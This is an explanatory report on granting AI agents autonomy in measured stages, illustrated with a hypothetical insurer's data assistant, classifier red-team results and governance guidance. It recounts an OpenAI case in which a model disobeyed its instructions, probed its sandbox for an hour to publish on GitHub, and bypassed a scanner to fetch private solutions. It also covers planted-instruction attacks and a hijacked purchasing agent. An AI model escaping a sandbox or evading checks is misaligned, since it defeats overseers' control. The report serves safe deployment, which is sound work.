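Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, wrote attacks meant to get past the classifier. Changes to the classifier lowered its miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%, and it improved even on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If each attack counts once, the upper bound on the success rate is about 4%, not the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give.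 The test also shows little about how much protection auto mode adds, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models without it.

In an independent test on deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks, Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. They attribute the difference to the workload and do not regard it as a contradiction. The insurer therefore can't adopt either figure and would have to measure the rate on its own staff's requests, which are often vague.

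Clearer requests should help. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents given vague instructions went beyond the intended scope in 60–77% of cases on shared infrastructure. It recommends naming the exact target, which mattered more than describing the intention precisely. A harness that makes it easy for an agent to ask questions also helps. The same small model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. In DelegationBench, agents that asked first took fewer unauthorised actions.

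Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation, and would rather run agents without access to data and tools that could do harm. He is right about the insurer's worst cases, because withholding a permission makes that particular action impossible, whereas a check that misses 11% only makes a disaster about nine times rarer.

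None of these tests checks for wrong figures. A query that filters on the reporting date is harmless to the database and within what the manager asked for, so these tests give no grounds for a classifier like this one to block it. The insurer still needs reviewed definitions and a measured error rate to deal with silent errors.

### Matching the check to the action

*SoK* (2025), a review of research on agent permissions, grades actions by how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how many people or systems it can affect. The three grades can differ widely for one action. For example, reading a medical report scores high on confidentiality but low on difficulty of undoing, because it changes nothing.

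For the insurer's assistant, the grades might lead to these checks:

| Composed action | Fixed limit | Further check before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Totals claims paid | Read-only account, 30 seconds, 1,000 rows | None |
| Reads medical reports | No access | None needed |
| Corrects the address on one claim | One row at most, inside a transaction | The clerk sees the old and new address |
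| Closes a group of claims | 100 rows at most, inside a transaction | The clerk sees the list after a dry run |
| Emails the regional offices | Eleven fixed addresses, one email each | A manager approves the plan and the final text |
| Investigates a jump in claims | Read-only account, a sandbox without internet access | A classifier reviews commands that the fixed limits don't cover |

Some companies already combine the checks in this way. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright and use the classifier to check the rest. One engineer goes back to approving each action himself when the agent's work will reach another team.

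The insurer can measure how often its managers catch faulty plans with the method Anthropic used on its testers. Every week or two, it could slip a fault into a plan, such as a twelfth address or the wrong quarter, and record whether the manager notices. The software should never be able to carry out the faulty plan, and managers should know that such tests take place. If they catch 18 of 20 faults, the interval for their catch rate runs from about 70% to 97%. Even 70% would be far better than the 13.6% in the tester study. The insurer could then use its own catch rate in the break-even rule.

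## How much freedom deployed agents are given

The insurer can now measure its assistant's errors and check its actions, but it may also want to know how much other organisations let their agents do. Researchers have measured this in several ways, and the same agent can look tightly controlled on one measure and almost independent on another.

### Five measures

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
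|---|---|---|
| Steps before a person steps in | How many actions the agent takes in a row | What those actions can change |
| Share of sessions with automatic approval | How often users turn off approval prompts | Whether they still watch and interrupt |
| Interventions per task | How often people correct or redirect the agent | Why the number changes |
| Length of uninterrupted work | How many minutes pass before the agent stops | How much it gets done in that time |
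| A model's rating of single tool calls | How risky and independent each action looks | What the calls add up to, and any later review |

Suppose one of the insurer's agents runs 40 read-only queries to find out why claims jumped, then reports back. Another only sends one letter to all policyholders. The first counts as freer because it takes more steps and works for longer, but only the second can do damage outside the company.

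A fall in the number of interventions is also ambiguous. If managers correct an agent three times per task instead of five, the agent may have improved, or the managers may be reading less of what it does.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades chemistry agents by the largest feedback loop an agent can complete without a person stepping in. At the lowest of four levels, the agent assists a person or follows a fixed workflow. At the second it revises its own calculations, at the third it reacts to laboratory results, and at the fourth it sets the research agenda. By this standard, an assistant that retries failed queries has less freedom than one that emails the regional offices and acts on their replies, however many queries the first one runs.

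### Short runs and fixed workflows

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that companies already use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in regular use or in a pilot.

Sixteen of the 20 teams use fixed workflows. One of these workflows helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks. It completes each step by itself but cannot change the order or the goals. Only one team lets its agent explore without such constraints. That agent runs in a sandbox, where software tests the results before anyone uses them.

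In the survey, 68% of systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Only 60 people answered this question, so the Wilson interval for the 68% is wide, from 56% to 79%.

The abstract also overstates one result a little, in reporting that 74% of systems depend primarily on human evaluation. Respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share that use human evaluation at all. About half (52%) use a language model as a judge, and 42% use fixed rules. With only 31 answers, the confidence interval for the 74% is 57% to 86%.

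Teams said they limited steps mainly because the problems are complex, the agent plans differently each time, and long runs are slow. They accepted less capable agents in return for control, because reliability was their biggest difficulty. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers, so they relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use.

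One team restricted its agent mainly to make it faster. It built a database of request types and the tool calls for each. When a new request resembles an old one, software runs the stored calls, which is far quicker than waiting for the model to work them out. The insurer might therefore want approved options for common questions even if its model could write every query correctly.

The sample is not representative. Pan and colleagues began with contacts at large technology companies and recruited survey respondents through events, an online course and their own networks. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as evidence of how teams think rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

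The study also left out agents that never reached a pilot. Those failed projects may have used fixed workflows just as often, so the study can't show that fixed workflows made the others succeed. The data is about a year old. The models that teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are much weaker than current ones, so some of these limits have probably loosened since.

### What Claude Code users allow

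Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did instead of asking them. The records cover Claude Code sessions and almost a million tool calls by other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models.

Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

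That is plausible, but the figures don't show how well people monitor agents. Users gave missing context or a correction in only 32% of the interruptions Anthropic analysed. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some users interrupted because they had got what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they give context or a correction in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed it.

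Experience may not explain the whole increase either. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning.

The share of sessions without approval prompts also depends on the default setting. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed it. A classifier now handles most approvals by default, so the share is a much weaker measure of how far users trust the agent.

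Claude Code also limits its own freedom by stopping to ask questions. It stops more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offers a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval or confirmation. The insurer can encourage such questions but shouldn't rely on them, because an agent that has misread "last quarter" without noticing won't ask what it means.

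### Few irreversible calls, but how many tasks?

Anthropic had Claude rate individual tool calls made by other companies' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes rated a call as involving a person when it did not, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

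The 0.8% can understate how many tasks are affected, because it is a share of calls and one task can contain many. In the earlier example of 1,200 calls for 100 requests a week, 0.8% would be about ten irreversible calls, which could affect one request in ten. Long programming tasks with many file edits, which make up a large part of Anthropic's sample, lower the percentage further.

The 0.8% also leaves out calls that do harm only by revealing information. One group of calls retrieved patients' medical records for whoever asked, and it had one of the higher risk scores in the study, 4.4 out of 10.

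People also appeared to take part in fewer of the calls on harder work, 67% on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. This is probably partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes later work in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR analysed roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Benzinga (2026) reports that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. This doesn't contradict the 0.8%, because a conversation can have serious consequences without any irreversible tool call. For example, a manager might copy a wrong total from Claude into the accounts herself.

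### Could models handle more freedom?

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, but if the claim is right, the insurer may be losing useful answers by restricting its assistant.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one agent turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic argues that users were making more use of abilities the models already had. But the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. A long turn also doesn't mean the agent did the work correctly.

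There is also evidence from Anthropic's own employees. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models would produce the same pattern even if they had no unused ability. The two figures also cover different work, since the success rate is for the hardest tasks and the intervention average is for all sessions.

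The comparison with METR's tests is the least convincing. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even very long Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. But an agent may finish such a task much faster than a person. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures can't be compared directly, yet still takes them together as a sign that models get less freedom than they can handle.

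METR's five-hour horizon is also for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the earlier example, the horizon at 95% is only about ten minutes. An organisation that needs 95% success may already be giving its agent as much freedom as the agent can use.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject.

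A session counted as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, so the remaining sessions weren't all failures. A model also judged each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by who corrected whom, and a session that goes well may make the user look more expert. Still, the results suggest that how much freedom a model can safely be given depends on who instructs it. A claims manager who knows which payments count as "paid" can probably delegate a longer task than someone in their first week.

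To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks, randomly assign them more or less freedom, and compare the errors. Anthropic's studies didn't do this. Agents can probably handle somewhat more freedom than they are given in programming, where tests catch many mistakes, but the insurer has little reason to assume the same for its own figures.

### Teams that moved the limits

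Will Larson's team at Imprint let a model mark finished code changes in a chat channel, but later took the task away from it. Engineers post proposed changes in the channel for colleagues to review. Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes how the model read the ten latest messages, looked up each change and put a "merged" mark on those that were finished. It worked well, except that it sometimes marked changes that were still open, and then nobody looked at them.

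The team moved the job to a script, which can use the same tools and call a model if necessary. Imprint still starts every new workflow with the model and writes code only when the model is too unreliable or too slow. Claude Code can almost always turn the old prompt into a script in one attempt, and engineers review the result. The insurer could have a model draft templates in the same way.

In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) let a language model write programs freely but made a check compulsory. One model, the Creator, writes a program that predicts how a material such as rubber or skin responds when stretched or squeezed. A second, the Inspector, checks the program against nine physical constraints and sends it back if it breaks any of them. The system exports only programs that pass.

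| Model | Exported programs that failed without the Inspector | With the Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53% | 40% |

Tacke and colleagues argue that a sound design guarantees nothing unless someone implements it correctly, so people have to check the implementation when a language model writes it. The Inspector halved the failures with Opus but removed only about a quarter of those with Kimi. The researchers identified the remaining failures with ordinary software that tests each constraint numerically. An organisation that has such software could make it the compulsory check, since it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

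### Using the rules and changing them

Software companies let agents work on code but give them little control over the rules for releasing it. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) reviews agents in delivery pipelines, the automated systems that test new code and release it. Many of these agents can repair code or rerun tests. Without a person's consent, however, none of those examined could change the release rules, the approval steps or the threshold for undoing a release. The review relies partly on vendors' documentation and isn't a complete survey, so there may be exceptions.

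The insurer can make the same distinction between using a reviewed definition and changing it, because a faulty change to the definition of claims paid affects every report that uses it, while a faulty query gives one manager a wrong number.

Barnes and colleagues warn that an agent's authority can grow through small extensions, each of which seems reasonable. The insurer might first let its assistant draft definitions for an analyst to review, then publish minor corrections, then publish new measures that resemble existing ones. The assistant would then largely control what "paid" means, although nobody had decided that it should.

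Zafin, which makes software for banks, similarly gives its agent freedom only within each step. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fixes the order of steps and the points at which people approve the work. Within a step, the agent chooses its own approach but must supply the required evidence. If something is unclear, it asks a question, and work stops until the question is answered.

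Zafin's own developers and their supervisors estimated that this reduced the effort for 49 software changes by 38% on one product and 76% on another. No comparison group did the work without the system. The case shows that a company can run such a design on real products, but it is weak evidence for the size of the savings.

### In-house data agents

Companies with large databases have given their internal assistants more freedom. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes an assistant that finds data, runs SQL and publishes reports. By May 2026, OpenAI's data platform held 90,000 datasets and had about 4,000 internal users, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*. Many tables look alike but mean different things, so choosing the right ones is harder than writing the query.

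OpenAI's head of data infrastructure said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* that the company launched the agent one department at a time and prepared background information for each group. The number of people with access shows demand for such an agent, but doesn't show that the agent's figures are right.

Meta's agent began with a narrower aim. *Inside Meta's Home Grown AI Analytics Agent* (2026) explains that data scientists kept getting similar questions about a familiar set of tables. One of them built a prototype that could run SQL on the company's data and used a few colleagues' past queries as background. An insurer that also gets similar questions repeatedly could cover many of them with templates.

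Accuracy remains a problem when the data is messy. Microsoft (2026) tested several agents on messy databases, and its own designs answered about 75% of the questions correctly. By the break-even rule, that is barely enough for a rough sense of the quarter.

Salesforce's internal Horizon Agent returns the SQL and some context along with each answer, which mainly helps staff who can read SQL.

### What the decisions depend on

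These teams made different choices, but four considerations explain most of the differences. The table applies them to four of the cases.

| Task | Can people undo a mistake? | Is checking cheap? | Could fixed options cover the task? | Who bears an error? | Freedom given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking finished code changes (Imprint) | Yes, once someone notices | Yes | Yes | The colleague waiting for a review | None, a script decides |
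| Preparing medical insurance approvals | Often too late | No | Largely | The clinic and the patient | Own approach within fixed steps |
| Updating code in a sandbox | Yes | Yes, with automatic tests | No | The team itself | Free exploration |
| Answering data questions (OpenAI) | Yes, until someone acts on the answer | Only for people who know the data | No | The employee who asked, and their readers | Writes its own SQL |

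Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed designed their systems so that mistakes could be reversed. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three used sandboxes or simulated environments. But being reversible doesn't make a mistake less harmful if nobody discovers it. Anyone at Imprint could have removed a wrong "merged" mark in a second, but the mark was a sign that they didn't need to look.

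Code is easier to check than most other work. Automatic tests can reject faulty code within minutes, whereas the team working on insurance approvals learns of a mistake only when a payment is lost or a patient's treatment is delayed. That team has a language model score its confidence in each answer. Experts review the answers with low scores, along with a random sample of those with high scores in case some are wrong.

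Whether a restriction makes an agent less useful depends on how much of its work the permitted actions cover. Imprint lost nothing by moving to a script, because the task was always the same. OpenAI can't write a fixed menu of queries for 90,000 datasets, so a similar restriction would leave most questions unanswered. The insurer is in between, since its twelve reports cover 70 of every 100 questions.

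Who bears the error is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the people who save time are often not the ones harmed by a mistake. About half of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey serve a company's own employees, and several teams released their agents internally first because mistakes there do less damage and experts are close at hand. Agents that deal with customers tend to follow fixed sequences of actions and need approval at critical points.

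A claims manager who asks for a rough total benefits from a quick answer and bears most of the harm from a wrong one, so she can reasonably decide how much risk to take. If the assistant closes the wrong claim, the department still saves time, but a policyholder waits for money. The insurer should include the policyholder's loss when it estimates the harm from an error, and someone outside the department should make that estimate.

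## How permission is widened in stages

The insurer can start the assistant on the twelve reports and add one permission at a time, each after the assistant has passed a gate, a condition that the insurer wrote down in advance. It can also write down in advance what will make it withdraw a permission.

### Six stages for the insurer's assistant

The plan below is an untested illustration. It assumes, as in earlier examples, that staff ask 30 questions a week that no report covers and that the harm from a silent error is 20 times the benefit of a right answer.

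| Stage | What the assistant may do | What the insurer measures | Gate to the next stage | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approved options only | Run one of the twelve reports | Coverage, and how often it picks the wrong report | The uncovered questions are too many and too varied for new reports | Nothing, as this is the starting point |
| 2. Shadow running | The same; it also writes queries for uncovered questions, which software runs only on a copy of the database | Silent errors, compared with the analysts' answers | At most 1 silent error in 60 answers | Repeated attempts to read forbidden tables |
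| 3. Analyst first | Show each query to an analyst, who corrects it or passes the answer on | Errors before correction, and the share of planted faults the analyst catches | At most 2 silent errors in 124 new answers, before correction | 3 silent errors in one week |
| 4. Read-only queries | Query two tables and answer staff directly | Ten random answers a week, which an analyst checks | No wrong change in 299 dry runs, and a successful test of the backups | 2 silent errors in 30 checked answers |
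| 5. Reversible changes | Change one record at a time, such as an address, once a clerk has seen the old and new values | Changes that clerks reject or reverse, and how long mistakes last | Managers catch at least 18 of 20 faults planted in plans | A change to the wrong customer's record |
| 6. The rest, with approval | Email the offices or close groups of claims after a manager approves | Planted faults caught, and any harm done | None, because the approval stays | A wrong email, or 5 missed faults out of 20 |

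Medical reports stay out of reach at every stage.

The requirement for leaving shadow running is fairly loose because an analyst still reads every query at the next stage. If she catches only half of the errors, the insurer can tolerate an error rate of about 8%, and at most one error in 60 answers is enough to rule out a higher rate. An assistant that errs 1% of the time has an 88% chance of passing. One that gets 24 of 30 questions right has almost no chance, and would stay in shadow running until better definitions reduced its errors or the insurer decided to use it only for rough totals.

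The next gate must rule out an error rate as high as 5%, because after that nobody checks the answers before staff read them. At 30 questions a week, the two gates together take just over six weeks.

Good queries are weak evidence that the assistant can change records safely, so stage five needs separate evidence. The insurer can test the assistant with dry runs of 299 past change requests. If every change is right, the error rate is probably below 1%.

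At stage four, the ten weekly checks cover 30 answers in three weeks. An assistant with a true error rate of 10% has an 82% chance of making at least two errors in those 30. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is only 45%, so the insurer would take about seven weeks on average to notice, and by then about ten wrong figures would have reached staff. An assistant that errs only 1% of the time would also be sent back by chance about once every two years. This is tolerable because reading 30 queries takes an analyst only about an hour a week.

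After a failure, the assistant should normally lose only the permission it misused. If it sends a wrong email, it loses the email tool but can still answer questions. The insurer should also withdraw permissions granted at earlier stages if the same cause affects them. For example, an assistant that emailed the wrong total because it misread "last quarter" will make the same mistake in its direct answers.

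### What real requests add to tests

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends gradual release because agents act on their own in changing surroundings, which makes it hard to test every outcome beforehand. At the insurer, for example, staff will phrase questions in ways the test didn't include, and the database will contain forgotten records.

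OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited use exposed failures that the tests had missed. The company was internally trying out a model that can work by itself for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only in Slack, the company's chat program, but the contest's rules asked for a public posting on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the result.

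Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier. In another case, a scanner blocked the new model from fetching other participants' private solutions, and the model worked around it. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so a check that reviews one action at a time may approve them all.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

1. It turned the observed failures into new tests.
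2. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, because it had found that its models became worse at this as runs grew longer.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
4. It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

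The pause is good evidence for having a return condition, but the replay is weaker evidence that the model was safe to bring back. OpenAI gives no figures for the replay and notes that the model would not necessarily repeat the same behaviour. One of the misses OpenAI rated as low severity was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before taking effect. The insurer should grade such an event by what the command would have done, because the next one may not time out.

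The contest also shows that an action that seems reversible may not be. The company quickly closed the public posting, but several contestants had already seen the idea and used it in later records. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, reported that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list as part of carrying out a user's request, and could not put the customer back. The insurer should therefore let a change into stage five only if it has reversed such a change in a test and nobody is likely to act on a wrong value before it is corrected. Correcting an address would normally qualify, but not an hour before the insurer posts a cheque to it.

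Stages also limit the damage while the error rate is unknown. If the assistant were wrong a fifth of the time, opening it to all staff would produce about six wrong figures a week. Opening it to one department that asks five such questions a week would produce one. However, that department would need almost 25 weeks to supply the 124 answers the gate requires. Shadow running avoids this delay because it can use every request without delivering any figures.

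A third reason for stages is that the insurer can test its checks before it depends on them. At stage three, it can judge how well the analyst reads queries by the faults she misses. If the first check it tested were a manager's approval of real emails, it would learn that a manager was careless only when the regional offices reported faulty emails.

### Autonomy for one session at a time

*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory agent with only two stages, E0 and E1. The agent, also called HERA, runs on Claude models and measures the electrical properties of very small devices inside a cryostat, a chamber cooled to extremely low temperatures. In E0, the agent writes the code for each measurement and a person runs it. In E1, the agent runs the measurements itself. In both stages, it analyses the data without asking.

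The agent moves from E0 to E1 in four steps:

1. The operator runs code that loads the device's safety limits. A setting outside the limits then causes an error before any hardware moves.
2. The operator grants autonomy with a phrase that the instructions for the session specify.
3. The agent reads the state of the equipment without changing it and compares it with a checklist, which might require the magnet to be at zero field.
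4. E1 starts only if every item on the list passes.

If the agent identifies any safety concern about the device or the equipment, it stops, notifies the operator and goes back to E0. It needs a new grant of autonomy before it can continue. The agent may not change a safety limit, and the operator can withdraw the grant at any time.

This return condition took effect during an early check on one device, when the current leaking through a control electrode rose faster than the voltage did, although the voltage was within the limits. The agent stopped and waited 11.4 hours for the operator, who ruled the leakage acceptable and let it go on. The stop was unnecessary, but a damaged device would have been worse than a night's delay. An insurer's agent could likewise stop and wait for a person when a total is within the permitted range but looks odd.

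In a blinded trial, HERA had to work out how the layers of carbon atoms in two devices were stacked. Its answers matched those an expert had sealed beforehand. Two successes are encouraging but weak evidence by themselves, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. The trial also did not compare E1 with E0, so it does not show whether the agent's results get worse when nobody reviews its measurements first.

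HERA's operator chooses the mode for each session, and the permission does not carry over to the next. The insurer could treat the quarterly email the same way. A manager would grant permission for one mailing, and software would withdraw it once the eleven emails had gone out. This keeps a permission from lasting longer than its task.

### What passing a stage does not prove

HERA also shows a limit of shadow running. Gomez and colleagues cut off the record of an earlier session just before the most important measurement and asked six models to design that measurement. Nobody carried out the designs, so the researchers could run 300 replays without using the cryostat. But 61 replays ended without a design to score, nearly always because the model called for another preliminary measurement first, and the record had no result for a measurement that nobody had made.

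The insurer would have the same difficulty with an agent in an open loop. In shadow running, software can run the agent's query on a copy of the database and return the result, so the agent can continue. But if the agent emails a branch to ask about a missing payment, it gets no reply, and nobody can score what it would have done next. Shadow running therefore gives good evidence about queries but much weaker evidence about tasks that involve other people.

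An agent that succeeds on one kind of request may fail on another. When Gomez and colleagues gave HERA a new task, finding superconductivity in a different device, the agent wrongly concluded in one session that the device did not superconduct. It had searched only part of the available range. One message from the operator corrected the error, and the researchers then added a rule to search the whole range before concluding that something is absent. An insurer's assistant could similarly report that there were no storm claims after searching only one of two claims systems.

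The choice of users can also make the evidence look too good. IMDA suggests releasing an agent to trained or experienced users first. This is sensible for safety because they are more likely to notice a wrong figure, but they also ask clearer questions. If only senior claims managers take part in stage four, the insurer should expect more errors when it admits new employees, and should check a fresh sample of answers then.

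Like tests, stages cannot rule out rare disasters. A disaster that occurs once in 1,000 answers has an 88% chance of not appearing in the 124 answers the insurer needs before it can move past stage three. The insurer therefore keeps its limits on rows, addresses and access even after the assistant has passed every gate.

A long run of good results can make a rare error more harmful, because staff have a reason to check the assistant less each time it passes a gate. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement by the country's digital ministry, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much because it has been reliable. The insurer should therefore keep planting faults after stage six begins, when managers have seen hundreds of correct plans and are least likely to expect a wrong one.

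### The release of auto mode

Anthropic also widened permission gradually with auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier takes over most approvals. Anthropic announced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to switch on. It made auto mode the default for some customers in August and extended it to other products in October.

| Date | Customers and product | Status |
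|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Code on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days | Optional preview |
| From 14 August | Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Default for new sessions |
| From 14 August | Claude Code for Enterprise, API and cloud customers | Still optional, to give administrators time to review the change |
| Late October | Most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Default for new sessions |

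In August, Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for the remaining Claude Code customers within about a month. In its October notice, it still promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. This step may therefore have taken longer than planned, although the notice is mainly about the other apps.

In March, Anthropic advised using auto mode in isolated environments. It then collected the evidence described earlier, including the study in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. By August, it recommended manual review mainly for high-stakes changes to live systems.

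Anthropic released auto mode gradually and published the test results with its decision to make it the default. The announcement gives no threshold that auto mode had to meet first, so outsiders can judge whether 89% is good enough but can't tell whether Anthropic would have held the release back at 75%. The insurer should write down its own threshold first.

Anthropic extended auto mode by customer and product, whereas the insurer plans to widen permission by kind of action, letting its assistant run queries directly but requiring approval for emails. Some of Anthropic's customers have made that distinction themselves. In Anthropic's account of three companies, a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto, which makes payroll software, checks every tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Both use auto mode for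 the rest of their work.

Gusto also found that auto mode had blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions, and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. But most of those blocks may be false alarms, so a company has to read a sample of them before it uses the number to justify wider permission.

### Official guidance and what is binding

IMDA says an organisation can release an agent gradually by starting with experienced users, a few trusted tools, or internal systems where mistakes do less harm. The insurer's plan mostly uses the second and third approaches. IMDA also distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes, with a possible audit afterwards. Singapore updated the framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that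 the update added case studies and advice on automation bias and agents from outside suppliers.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) on 1 May 2026. The joint guidance recommends increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or roll them back. It also says that the system's designers or operators, and never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval.

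One of the agencies' examples shows why early decisions about permissions need review. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its payments, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and checks the permissions only when it installs the agent. Later, an attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses. The attacker can then approve payments and change contracts, and the records look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. In a staged plan, someone would have to justify each permission separately, and regular reviews would let the company remove those the agent no longer needs.

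The agencies are stricter than this plan in one respect. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and claims records are sensitive. Taken literally, this advice would stop the insurer before stage four. But the same document explains how people should approve high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further. A cautious insurer could begin stage four with a copy of the claims data that omits names and addresses.

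Neither document says how many successful trials are enough. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) doesn't either. It describes four stages, from agents that only make recommendations to agents that work independently within set policies, and argues that demonstrated reliability should decide when an agent advances. Its example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is an illustration with no measured results. So far, the argument for stages rests on reasoning and individual cases, not on experiments that compare gradual with immediate release.

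Singapore's framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The joint guidance also consists of recommendations. An insurer could therefore skip the stages without breaking a legal requirement in either document, but it would still be responsible if the assistant disclosed a customer's records.

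Binding rules are increasing alongside this guidance. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) points to American government procurement requirements, the EU AI Act and a new Chinese policy on agents, and advises companies to keep records of how they reduce risk. The EU act sets requirements for human oversight and traceability, but Cheng and colleagues note that it and similar frameworks do not prescribe how an organisation should give an agent more autonomy over time. A dated file with each gate, the test results and the name of the person who approved the next stage would be useful evidence under most such rules, and keeping it would take the insurer almost no effort.

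### Lost work, pressure and new models

A staged plan delays useful work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although this may be because the most productive teams adopted it sooner. If Anthropic is right that models can already handle more freedom than they get, some of the delay is unnecessary.

The insurer would lose little time by widening permission for queries in stages. Suppose a right answer saves 20 minutes, as before, and the assistant has an error rate of 1%. Releasing it at once would save a net eight hours or so a week, so two weeks of shadow running would forgo about 16 hours. The analyst stage would lose no time on balance, because at this error rate the hour a week that the analyst spends reading queries is about equal to the time saved by catching errors. But if the assistant has an error rate of 20%, releasing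 it at once would lose about 64 hours over two weeks. Shadow running is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the error rate is 20% rather than 1%. A chance that high seems plausible before any testing, given that even the best model in Sarı's test got about one question in eight wrong.

The insurer can also shorten the wait by testing the assistant on questions that staff sent to analysts in earlier months. It should not show these questions to the team that improves the assistant, or the team will tune it to pass the gate.

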